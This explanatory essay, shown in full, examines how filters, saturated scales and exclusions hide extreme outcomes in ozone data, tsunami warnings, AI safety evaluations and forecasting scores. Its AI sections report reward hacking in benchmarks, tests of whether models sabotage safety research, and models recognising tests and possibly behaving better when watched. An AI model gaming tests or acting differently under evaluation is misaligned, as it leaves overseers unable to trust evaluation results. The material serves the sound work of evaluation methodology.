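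Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on ozone data at NASA, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. Calculating the amount of ozone from this light is mathematically unstable unless the software starts with a rough estimate of how ozone varies with height. The software therefore used 21 standard profiles, whose total ozone ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (One Dobson unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure.) The software could not reliably process readings far outside this range, so it flagged them.

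In a letter in IMS Bulletin, McPeters wrote that the software flagged measurements below 180 units. Nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. The satellite instrument took about 50 million measurements a year, and encoding or transmission errors were bound to make some of them wrong. McPeters stressed that the software never simply threw data out, and traced the myth that it did to a colleague's wrong answer on the television programme NOVA.

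Data processing was running about nine months late, so the team did not process the October 1983 readings until June 1984. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. McPeters's earlier letter gives the date as July 1984, and *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017) gives August. All three dates are at least nine months before the British paper appeared.

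The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design lifetime of one year, but soon ruled out a fault. The team then compared the satellite's readings with those from the trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180, but its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths and later withdrew the data. The British station at Halley Bay had correct readings but did not send them to the international archive that NASA used. New data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984.

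The team submitted a conference abstract in December 1984. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their paper in May 1985, and NASA presented its map of the hole that August.

The range check therefore delayed the team very little in 1984. The demand for confirmation added about four months, and Bhartia and McPeters blame the lack of valid comparison data for the delay in reporting. But slow processing had already caused a delay of eight months, and another eight passed between the abstract and the conference. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm low values at Halley Bay, but the letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments, and nobody at NASA had processed the relevant data yet.

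It was reasonable for the team to ask for confirmation, because the satellite was old and scientists expected global ozone to fall by only about 1% a decade. The mistake was to question only the readings that looked abnormal. The team investigated the satellite's correct readings but accepted the station's wrong ones, which a range check could not catch because they fell within the normal range.

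The flags may also have hidden a warning in earlier years. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, remembers working for a NASA contractor in 1978 and plotting where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. One type of failure was an ozone level below a limit of about 200 units, and the failures were mostly over the Antarctic. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter. Kleespies considers it an early sign of ozone destruction. This is doubtful because readings from so short a period cannot establish a decline, though similar plots for each later year might have done so.

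A reader's comment below Gavin's article quotes a related complaint from Farman. Farman recalled that the software had flagged something like 70% of one October's data and that nobody had told users how much it was disregarding.

### Earthquakes too large for the scale

An instrument saturates when its reading stops rising while the quantity it measures keeps rising. The effect resembles clipping, except that an analyst can't go back to the original value, because the instrument never recorded it.

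Saturation affected the first tsunami warnings after the Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011. Tsunamis can reach the Japanese coast within minutes, so the Japan Meteorological Agency issues its first warning about three minutes after an earthquake. It bases the warning on a quick magnitude estimate calculated from seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Ozaki (2011), in *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*, explains that this estimate saturates for magnitudes substantially above 8. Above that level, a larger earthquake produces stronger long-period waves but almost the same short-period waves.

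The quick estimate for Tohoku was 7.9, while the final magnitude was 9.0. The energy an earthquake releases grows by a factor of about 10^1.5 for each unit of magnitude, so the difference corresponds to

10^(1.5 × 1.1) ≈ 45

times as much energy. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in the region, so staff considered the estimate appropriate. Like the ozone readings from the South Pole, the wrong number was plausible and passed.

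The agency's forecasts of the tsunami's height rose as follows:

| Time of warning | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:49 (three minutes after the earthquake) | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | Over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 15:30 | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |

The first large waves reached the coast at around 15:30, about the same time as the highest warning for Iwate and Fukushima was issued. Surveys later found traces of waves up to 16 metres high around the measuring station at Ofunato in Iwate, where the first forecast had been 3 metres. The Japan Meteorological Agency acknowledges that the low forecasts may have led people to believe the seawalls would hold, and may have delayed their evacuation. Its announcements of small first waves, such as one of 0.2 metres, may have had the same effect. About 20,000 people died or went missing, and it is hard to know how many of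 them would have left sooner after a better forecast.

The agency had a second method, which uses long waves, takes about 15 minutes and does not saturate in the same way. But the shaking also saturated most of the seismometers in Japan that this method needed. The agency obtained a magnitude of 8.8 only after about 50 minutes, using seismic data from around the world. Segawa reported in *The Asahi Shimbun* (*Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*) that one of the agency's observatories had calculated the magnitude accurately after ten minutes, but that the agency did not use the figure to revise its early warnings. Instead, the agency based its first two upgrades to the warnings on sea levels measured by offshore buoys.

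The tsunami also destroyed or cut off gauges on the coast. The agency published their last readings as minimum values, such as "8.5 meters or higher" at Miyako, which prevents readers from mistaking them for the wave's full height. Since 2013, when its quick estimate of an earthquake's magnitude may be too low, the agency has assumed the largest magnitude it considers possible for the area. This will sometimes overestimate a tsunami, but the agency accepts this because a corrected warning may not reach people after a power cut.

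### Test runs that evaluators exclude

Evaluators of AI models often have good reasons to exclude a test run. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tests agents that do tasks for consumers, with software simulating the user. An audit of all 1,910 exchanges with the simulated user found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. Counting runs with these errors would blame the agent for the simulated user's mistakes. The study's written rules exclude a run only from the measures that the error affects, and require a repeat if the test setup decided the outcome.

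When there are few exclusions, their effect on the result is easy to check. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem had stopped one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. Counting that run as a failure would lower the model's success rate from 100% to 92%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

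The analysis of why agents fail in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, began with 746 failed trials. It excluded 141 because the infrastructure had crashed and 79 because there was too little evidence, which left 526. Reward hacking occurred in 81 of these (15.4%). The share among all 746 failed trials would be 10.9% if none of the excluded trials involved reward hacking and 40.3% if all of them did. The true figure is probably much nearer the lower end, since infrastructure often crashes for reasons unrelated to the agent.

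However, the agent itself may cause some crashes. An agent that deletes files the test needs, or fills the disk, can crash the whole environment. Its run may then look like a technical fault, and a repeat run would probably replace it with a more typical result.

What matters is whether severe runs are more likely than others to fail the check. If an evaluator excludes a share *a* of all runs and a share *b* of the severe ones, then

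reported share of severe runs = true share × (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)

Exclusions make the sample smaller but don't bias the result when they remove the same fraction of severe runs as of all runs. If they remove 10% of all runs but 60% of the severe ones, the reported share of severe runs is only 0.4/0.9, or 44%, of the true share.

### A gate that removed chemical and biological requests

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear example of uneven exclusion. The researchers studied whether AI models refuse harmful requests less often when part of the request is in Chinese or Spanish. Each request had nine versions with different combinations of languages. A judge model (an AI model that grades text) checked whether each version kept the original intent. A request entered the main analysis only if all nine versions passed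 this check and a few simpler ones.

| Type of request | Before the checks | After the checks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and bullying | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 39 | 98% |
| Other illegal acts | 42 | 40 | 95% |
| Requests from the AdvBench dataset | 60 | 56 | 93% |
| General harm | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Misinformation | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Chemical and biological | 17 | 3 | 18% |
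| Copyright | 28 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 245 | 190 | 78% |

The 17 chemical and biological requests needed 153 verdicts, one for each version. The judge returned an empty reply for 105 of them (69%), compared with 12 of 2,052 (0.6%) for all other requests. Zhou and colleagues do not give a cause. A safety filter on the judge model is a plausible explanation, since *AURA-Eval* (2026), which evaluates how agents act in risky situations, attributes six missing answers from leading models to their providers' safety filters.

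The checks cut the share of chemical and biological requests in the test from 6.9% to 1.6%. A model could do the most harm by answering these requests, so an indicator built on the 190 requests that remain would reveal little about the worst kind of misuse. But the judge also rejected most versions of the copyright requests, including 24 unaltered English originals, so severity does not explain all the exclusions.

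The exclusions were defensible for the original purpose. Zhou and colleagues wanted to compare versions of the same request, which requires a complete set, and they published the losses for each type. They also had a good reason to treat empty answers from the tested models as missing data, because counting ten of them as failures to refuse would have inflated two of the main differences by 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points.

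### Unrealistic scenarios and models that suspect a test

Evaluators also worry about tests that no longer resemble real use. Many use Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tested model's environment, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks at every turn whether the auditor's behaviour is realistic. In *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' version of the tool, this filter is off by default. When switched on, it requires a realism score of at least 0.6.

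Such a filter may remove severe scenarios more often than mild ones. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to make audits more realistic by improving the user prompts. The prompts became more realistic but the full transcripts did not, partly because the scenarios were harmful. People rarely ask an AI agent to do something that could end in disaster, so a scenario in which they do looks artificial.

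To make audits for reward hacking more realistic, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised the "realism win rate", the share of comparisons in which a judge model rates an audit transcript as more realistic than a real one, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The measured rate of hacking did not change significantly. This is reassuring for reward hacking, which is common and usually minor, but the result may not hold for catastrophic misbehaviour.

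Judgements of realism are unreliable. *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* found that judges rate a transcript as more realistic when they see it second, so a strict cut-off would exclude some runs more or less by chance. The judgement also depends on which real transcripts are used for comparison. If they are all harmless, a judge can spot the audit by its misbehaviour alone. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids this by including 10 sessions with real misbehaviour among its 30 real sessions.

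The scoring instructions in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tell the judge that an unrealistic scenario does not necessarily invalidate concerning behaviour, although it makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which is a reason to exclude such runs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic and OpenAI models would sabotage safety research. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of runs without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Excluding all these runs would have removed more than a third of the Sonnet 4.5 runs with reasoning.

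Souly and colleagues also point out that the task itself can make a model suspect a test, because many of the dangers they test for arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably do not yet give to models. Suppose a model suspects a test in 36% of all runs but in 80% of those that could end in severe harm, and that its suspicion does not change its behaviour. Excluding the suspicious runs would then cut the reported share of severe harm to 0.20/0.64, or about 31%, of the true share.

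Petri can exclude such runs without anyone deciding to. When the model under test refuses or suspects a test, the auditor may return to an earlier point and try again, which splits the conversation into branches. Suppose the model sabotages its task in the first of four branches, remarking that this may be a test, and behaves well in the other three. Counting only the last branch would miss the sabotage, counting sabotage on any branch would include it, and averaging over branches would give 25%. Souly and colleagues measured all three and found no confirmed sabotage on any branch, so the choice of measure did not affect that result.

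It is unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* withdrew its earlier view that a correlation in its data was clear evidence that GPT-5 avoids deception because it recognises a test. Because the size and even the direction of the effect are unknown, an evaluator should publish the result both with and without the runs in which the model suspected a test.

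Results can depend heavily on such choices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success (eWeek, 2026). The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) deals sensibly with another kind of doubtful run in METR's public data, excluding runs with fatal errors from all but one version of its analysis.

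### Cases on which judges disagree

Judge models often give uncertain verdicts, and evaluators commonly exclude those cases. The collection of agent incidents does this with a confidence cut-off. *AURA-Eval* excludes cases in which three judges reach no majority, which make up less than 3% of cases for every model. In the study of consumer agents, most of the runs with no measurement had none because two graders disagreed.

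A requirement for agreement affects harmful answers much more than harmless ones. In a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, two judges graded 2,376 answers from Google's Gemini. Both called 147 of them unsafe, one judge alone called another 5 unsafe, and the other judge alone called 266 unsafe. The evaluator's rule determines the result:

| Rule | Unsafe answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges must call the answer unsafe | 147 of 2,376 | 6.2% |
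| Exclude answers on which they disagree | 147 of 2,105 | 7.0% |
| One judge is enough | 418 of 2,376 | 17.6% |

Excluding the disagreements removes 11% of all answers but 65% of those that at least one judge considered unsafe. The same judges disagreed only 49 times on whether the model had refused.

Many of the contested cases may be false alarms. When people later checked 185 answers from the main study, they found 15 unsafe ones. One of the judges had marked 20 answers as unsafe, including 14 of those 15 and six false alarms. It may be right to ignore such disagreements when estimating an ordinary rate of unsafe answers. But in a search for rare disasters, finding 14 of 15 cases is well worth six false alarms, and people can read the contested answers themselves.

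### Severity scales with a top grade

A run that passes every check may still be more harmful than the scale can record. Petri's judge uses a scale from 1 to 10 to score how concerning a model's behaviour is, and a model that ruins one company's records could receive the same 10 as one that helps to start a pandemic. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used this scale to compare ways of editing training data, with 1,500 audits for each. The mean scores ranged from 2.82 to 3.04. If one audit's score rose from 1 to 10, the mean for that method would rise by 9/1,500, or 0.006, however great the harm. That is less than 3% of the gap between the highest and lowest means.

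Grades for dangerous capabilities have the same weakness. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity, above "High", if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. A model that barely meets one condition and a model that could disable a country's power supply would both be "Critical". Readers therefore couldn't tell from two "Critical" grades in a row whether the danger had grown. A developer may not need a finer scale to choose safeguards, though, if the grade already triggers the strictest ones.

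Tests also saturate when models reach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench, so no later model can score higher, even if it is much more capable. On the simulated company network Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The success rate went from the minimum to the maximum between one model and the next, and it cannot distinguish the two that succeeded. AISI built Zero Energy as part of a series of harder networks after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier, weakly defended one in April 2026. By December, the hardest network in the series had also saturated.

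## Probability limits and accuracy scores in forecasting

Forecasting platforms often don't accept probabilities at or near 0% or 100%. The lower limit matters most for tail outcomes, whose probabilities can be far below it. Most of the filters described so far remove a catastrophe from an indicator, but a lower limit makes it look more likely than the forecaster believes.

### Why some forecasters cannot enter 0%

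The main reason for a lower limit is the log score, one of the two common scoring rules. A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is −0.01 if that probability was 99%, −4.6 if it was 1%, and minus infinity if it was 0%. A single score of minus infinity makes the forecaster's average minus infinity too, however accurate their other forecasts are.

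Metaculus derives all its scores from the log score. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, forecasts on yes-or-no questions must be between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible log score is ln(0.001) = −6.9. On the Baseline scale, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast would score 100, scores can range from −897 to +99.9.

Researchers who test AI forecasters take similar precautions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when computing the log score. *AlphaBet* (2026) instead instructs its models never to give an outcome a probability of 0 or 1 unless it is truly impossible or certain.

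A floor also protects forecasters against mistakes in the recorded outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) works through an example in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share *η* of outcomes is recorded wrongly. A forecaster who knows every true probability then has an average log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) of ½ + *η*. If the platform clips forecasts to the range from *t* to 1 − *t*, the average loss becomes

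½ + *η* − *t*(1 + 2*η*) − ln(1 − *t*)

The expected loss is lowest when the probability floor *t* is 2*η*/(1 + 2*η), roughly twice the error rate *η*. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the best floor is about 2%. This floor improves the score even of a forecaster who knows every true probability, though only by about 0.0002 per question.

This is a good reason to clip forecasts before grading them, but not before publishing them. If each of a million questions concerned an event with a one-in-a-million chance, and 0.1% of outcomes were recorded wrongly, about 1,000 questions would be recorded as "yes", and all but about one of those records would be mistakes. A forecast of 0.1% on every question would match the records closely but overstate each event's probability a thousandfold.

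### What a floor does to a small probability

The table shows what readers would see if a platform applied a floor of 0.1% or 1%.

| Forecaster's probability | Published with a 0.1% floor | Published with a 1% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

If an event with a 1-in-10,000 chance would kill a million people, the 1% floor raises the calculated expected deaths from 100 to 10,000. The error gets worse when someone combines many questions. For 100 independent events that each have a 1-in-10,000 chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1.0%. Using the published figures instead gives 9.5% with a 0.1% floor and 63% with a 1% floor.

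A floor also hides every difference below it. If new evidence raised a probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 2,000, the forecast on Metaculus would stay at 0.1%. That number would be too high both before and after the new evidence, and it would not show the 500-fold increase. Hiding the increase is the more serious fault for anyone who uses the forecast as an early warning.

For questions with numerical answers, Metaculus adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every forecast curve, so no value within the question's range has a density near zero. A completely even forecast has a height of 1, so the layer spreads about 1% of probability over the range, and the top tenth of the range always receives about 0.1% from it. For values beyond the range, forecasters give only the total probability of exceeding the upper bound. If a question about deaths had an upper bound of one million, the forecast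 wouldn't show how much of that probability was for 1.1 million deaths and how much was for 100 million. An analyst who counted everything above the bound as one million deaths would understate the expected harm, even if the probability was too high.

The effect of a floor also depends on whether it applies to the forecast or only to the score. On Metaculus, a forecaster who believes the chance is one in a million has to enter 0.1%. *Forecast-Dojo* keeps the original forecast and limits only its penalty, but this changes which forecast scores best. On a yes-or-no question, forecasts of 0% and 0.1% receive the same penalty if the event happens, and 0% scores slightly better if it doesn't. With that floor, 0% earns the best expected score for any event whose true probability is below about 0.27%. A model trained on such a score could learn to forecast 0% for every catastrophe that rare.

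Limiting scores can also hide serious errors. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) grades predictions of how mathematical texts continue, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its main score floors the log-likelihood of each token at −2, so any probability below 13.5% counts as 13.5%. The main model settings ranked in the same order with a floor of −3. At lower floors, catastrophic errors on individual tokens became visible for the weakest settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. With one of the two models used for scoring, they appeared at a floor of −5.

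### Rounding to zero and asking for "1 in X"

Rounding can remove a risk completely. On a form that accepts only whole percentages, a 0.4% chance of a million deaths becomes 0%, which omits 4,000 expected deaths. A 0.6% chance becomes 1%, so a small change in opinion around 0.5% can determine whether the risk is counted at all.

The wording of the question can change the answer by much more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answers were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. The institute then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Respondents then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

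The median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, and from 2% to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The original answers were 750,000 and 600,000 times higher. In a population of 8 billion, a 5% risk corresponds to 400 million expected deaths and a 1 in 15 million risk to about 530. No probability floor used by a forecasting platform distorts a risk by nearly this much.

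The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the survey can't separate their effects. The examples clearly influenced some people. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director describes a follow-up survey that left out the lowest examples. Several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger suggests that they may be badly calibrated, or may only have wanted to say that the risk is very low. If they only meant that the risk is very low, multiplying their answers by a death toll makes no sense.

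Percentages can be just as hard to interpret. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%. The format may have less influence on experts who have thought about a risk for years, but at the time of the interview the institute had not tried the second version on them.

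In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note that people tend to give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them, and too little otherwise. They propose reversing the question, so that forecasters choose the number of deaths that corresponds to a probability of 50%, 1% or 0.1%. They also propose tree diagrams that break a catastrophe into steps. A forecaster who gives each of three successive steps a 10% chance arrives at 1 in 1,000 without judging so small a number directly. Researchers can test these methods on events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning. In the interview, Karger reported early results from a few hundred people in which some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others.

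Some forecasters may be tempted to exaggerate small risks because policymakers ignore anything below a "noticeability threshold" of perhaps 1%. Karger and colleagues would rather educate policymakers than distort the forecasts. They are right, because once forecasters raise a risk to 1% to get attention, nobody can compare it with a risk that really is 1%.

### Brier and log scores for rare events

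The other common scoring rule is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), although Karger and colleagues use a version that doubles these scores.

Both rules are proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus gives an example of an improper rule, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% would earn 0.72 on average, while a false forecast of 5% would earn 0.80.

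The two rules treat errors at the low end very differently. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the error adds the following to the expected loss:

Brier: (*p* − *q*)²

log: *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Suppose the true probability is 10⁻³ and the forecast is 10⁻⁶. The added Brier loss is 0.000999², or about 10⁻⁶, and the added log loss is about 0.006. The next table gives both losses for several forecasts of the same event.

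| Forecast when the true probability is 0.1% | Added Brier loss | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | Infinite |
| 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 10% | 0.0098 | 0.0997 |

Under the Brier score, understating a 0.1% risk a thousandfold carries about the same expected penalty as forecasting 50.1% for a fair coin toss. Overstating the risk tenfold carries a penalty about 81 times as large. A forecaster scored this way therefore loses almost nothing by rounding every small risk down to zero. The log score penalises the two errors about equally, and Karger and colleagues recommend log-based rules for forecasts of existential risk.

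The Brier score is still the basis of prominent rankings. ForecastBench, which compares AI models with human forecasters, uses the Brier Index as its main measure:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on short-range questions) scored 70.6% and the best AI systems scored 67.9%. If the superforecasters had made the thousandfold error on every question, their index would have fallen by about 0.0002 percentage points. ForecastBench also adjusts scores for question difficulty, as Epoch AI explains, but this adjustment is unlikely to make such an error visible.

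It takes a long record to identify the better forecaster of rare events with the log score. Suppose two people answer independent questions about events that each have a 0.1% chance. One always gives the correct probability and the other always says one in a million. Until an event happens, the second forecaster gains a lead of 0.001 per question. When one does happen, the second forecaster's score drops by 6.9 more than the first's. The worse forecaster is therefore ahead as long as no event has happened, and the chance of that is 96% after 38 questions, 90% after 100 and 37% after 1,000. The better forecaster has a 95% chance of leading only after about 3,000 questions.

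A forecaster can also score very well on rare events without knowing anything about them. If one event in 1,000 happens, someone who always forecasts 0% has a Brier score of 0.001, which corresponds to a Brier Index of 96.8%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, therefore compares their scores with those of a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen. This check is useful for ordinary questions, but for events this rare the comparison forecaster would always say 0.1% and score 0.000999, so the check barely distinguishes a sound estimate from a forecast of 0%.

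Studies of scoring rules usually avoid the problem by using more common events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares scoring rules as training rewards for AI models and tests the resulting models on 965 questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". If each question had concerned a 1-in-1,000 event, about one would have resolved "yes", and that one outcome could have determined which reward looked best.

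### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how accurate they were on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. The other AI questions were about scores on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

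| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single event that happens after a forecaster gave it a 2.3% probability is weak evidence against the forecaster, since about one in 43 such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but weaker than four independent ones would be, because rapid progress in language models probably contributed to all four.

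The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the tournament as a whole. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, though the superforecasters were closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

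Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. An algorithm that never predicts such events scores well on these questions until one happens.

The institute then divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. One possible reason is that 38 questions measure accuracy too roughly to reveal a weak relationship. Karger had suggested another reason before the results were in: the beginning of an exponential curve looks like a flat line. People who disagree strongly about 2100 may therefore make similar forecasts for 2024, in which case the early outcomes can't show which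 of them is right. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Selecting forecasters by past accuracy

A platform can use past accuracy to decide whose forecasts count, or to give accurate forecasters more weight. There is a case for this on ordinary questions. In the tournament's accuracy review, a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

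For tail outcomes, such a gate may exclude the forecasters who give the correct probabilities. Suppose ten forecasters have each answered the same 100 questions about independent events, each with a 0.1% chance of happening. Five always gave the correct probability and five always said one in a million. There is a 90% chance that none of the events happened, in which case the five overconfident forecasters have the best scores. If the platform then admitted only the top half, it would exclude all five who were right, and the published average for the next such event would fall from 0.05% to one in a million, a factor of 500.

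The tournament does not show that this happens in practice. Accuracy and views on long-run risk were almost unrelated, so admitting only the most accurate quarter of participants would probably not have consistently raised or lowered the risk estimates. But admitting only superforecasters would have lowered them, because domain experts were more worried about most long-run risks. The two groups were almost equally accurate, so their accuracy gives no reason to exclude either.

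Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve quickly, not on tail risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) make this point in reply to Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme events, who had criticised the use of forecasting tournaments to assess such risks. They say the research was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required quickly resolved questions, and was never meant to assess tails. It sought to predict as many events as possible with few false alarms, whereas Taleb would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a danger to the whole system.

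A platform can reasonably use past accuracy to exclude careless forecasters, but it has much less reason to use it to rank the rest on a question about a 1-in-10,000 event. Their arguments, and how well they use what is known about similar events, are better evidence. Karger advises anyone choosing between the two groups' estimates to try both. If both lead to the same decision, it doesn't matter which group is right. If they lead to different decisions, the decision-maker should be uncertain about which to make.

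### When two scores rank the same forecasts in opposite order

Even with enough outcomes, the choice of score can reverse a ranking. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had language models forecast quantities that may grow rapidly and then collapse. They compared the Brier score at a single threshold, such as whether a country's treasury will exceed its current level, with a score that covers the whole range of possible values. This second score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

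CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most *z*, *y* is the actual value, and the term in bold is 1 where *z* is at least *y* and 0 elsewhere. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score.

Suppose forecast A gives an outbreak an 80% chance of 50 cases and a 20% chance of 200, while forecast B gives it a 90% chance of 50 cases and a 10% chance of 10,000. The threshold question is whether there will be more than 100 cases.

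| Outcome and score | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, Brier | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 50 cases, CRPS | 6 | 99.5 |
| 10,000 cases, Brier | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 cases, CRPS | 9,896 | 8,060 |

If there are 50 cases, B has the better Brier score because it was more confident that the outbreak would stay below 100, but a much worse CRPS because its upper estimate was far off. If the large outbreak happens, B has the worse Brier score and the better CRPS. If these are the only two possible outcomes, B has the better average CRPS only when the large outbreak happens more than about 5% of the time.

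Merrill and colleagues based their main test on FreeCiv, an empire-building strategy game. They stopped games between AI players at a certain turn, described the situation in words and asked models to forecast values such as treasury and population. On separate yes-or-no questions, more capable models tended to do better, with a rank correlation between capability and accuracy of +0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. On the matching numerical questions at the longest horizon, they tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.42.

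Both scores were calculated from the same numerical forecasts to check that the type of question did not explain the difference between them. For the four quantities that often fall during a game, the correlation was +0.50 with the single-threshold Brier score and −0.50 with the CRPS.

The models overstated the upper tail of their forecasts. Each forecast consisted of five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. More capable models detected the growth and raised the highest percentile to follow it, while the lowest changed little. When the growth ended, their upper estimates were far above the outcome. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still extended the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

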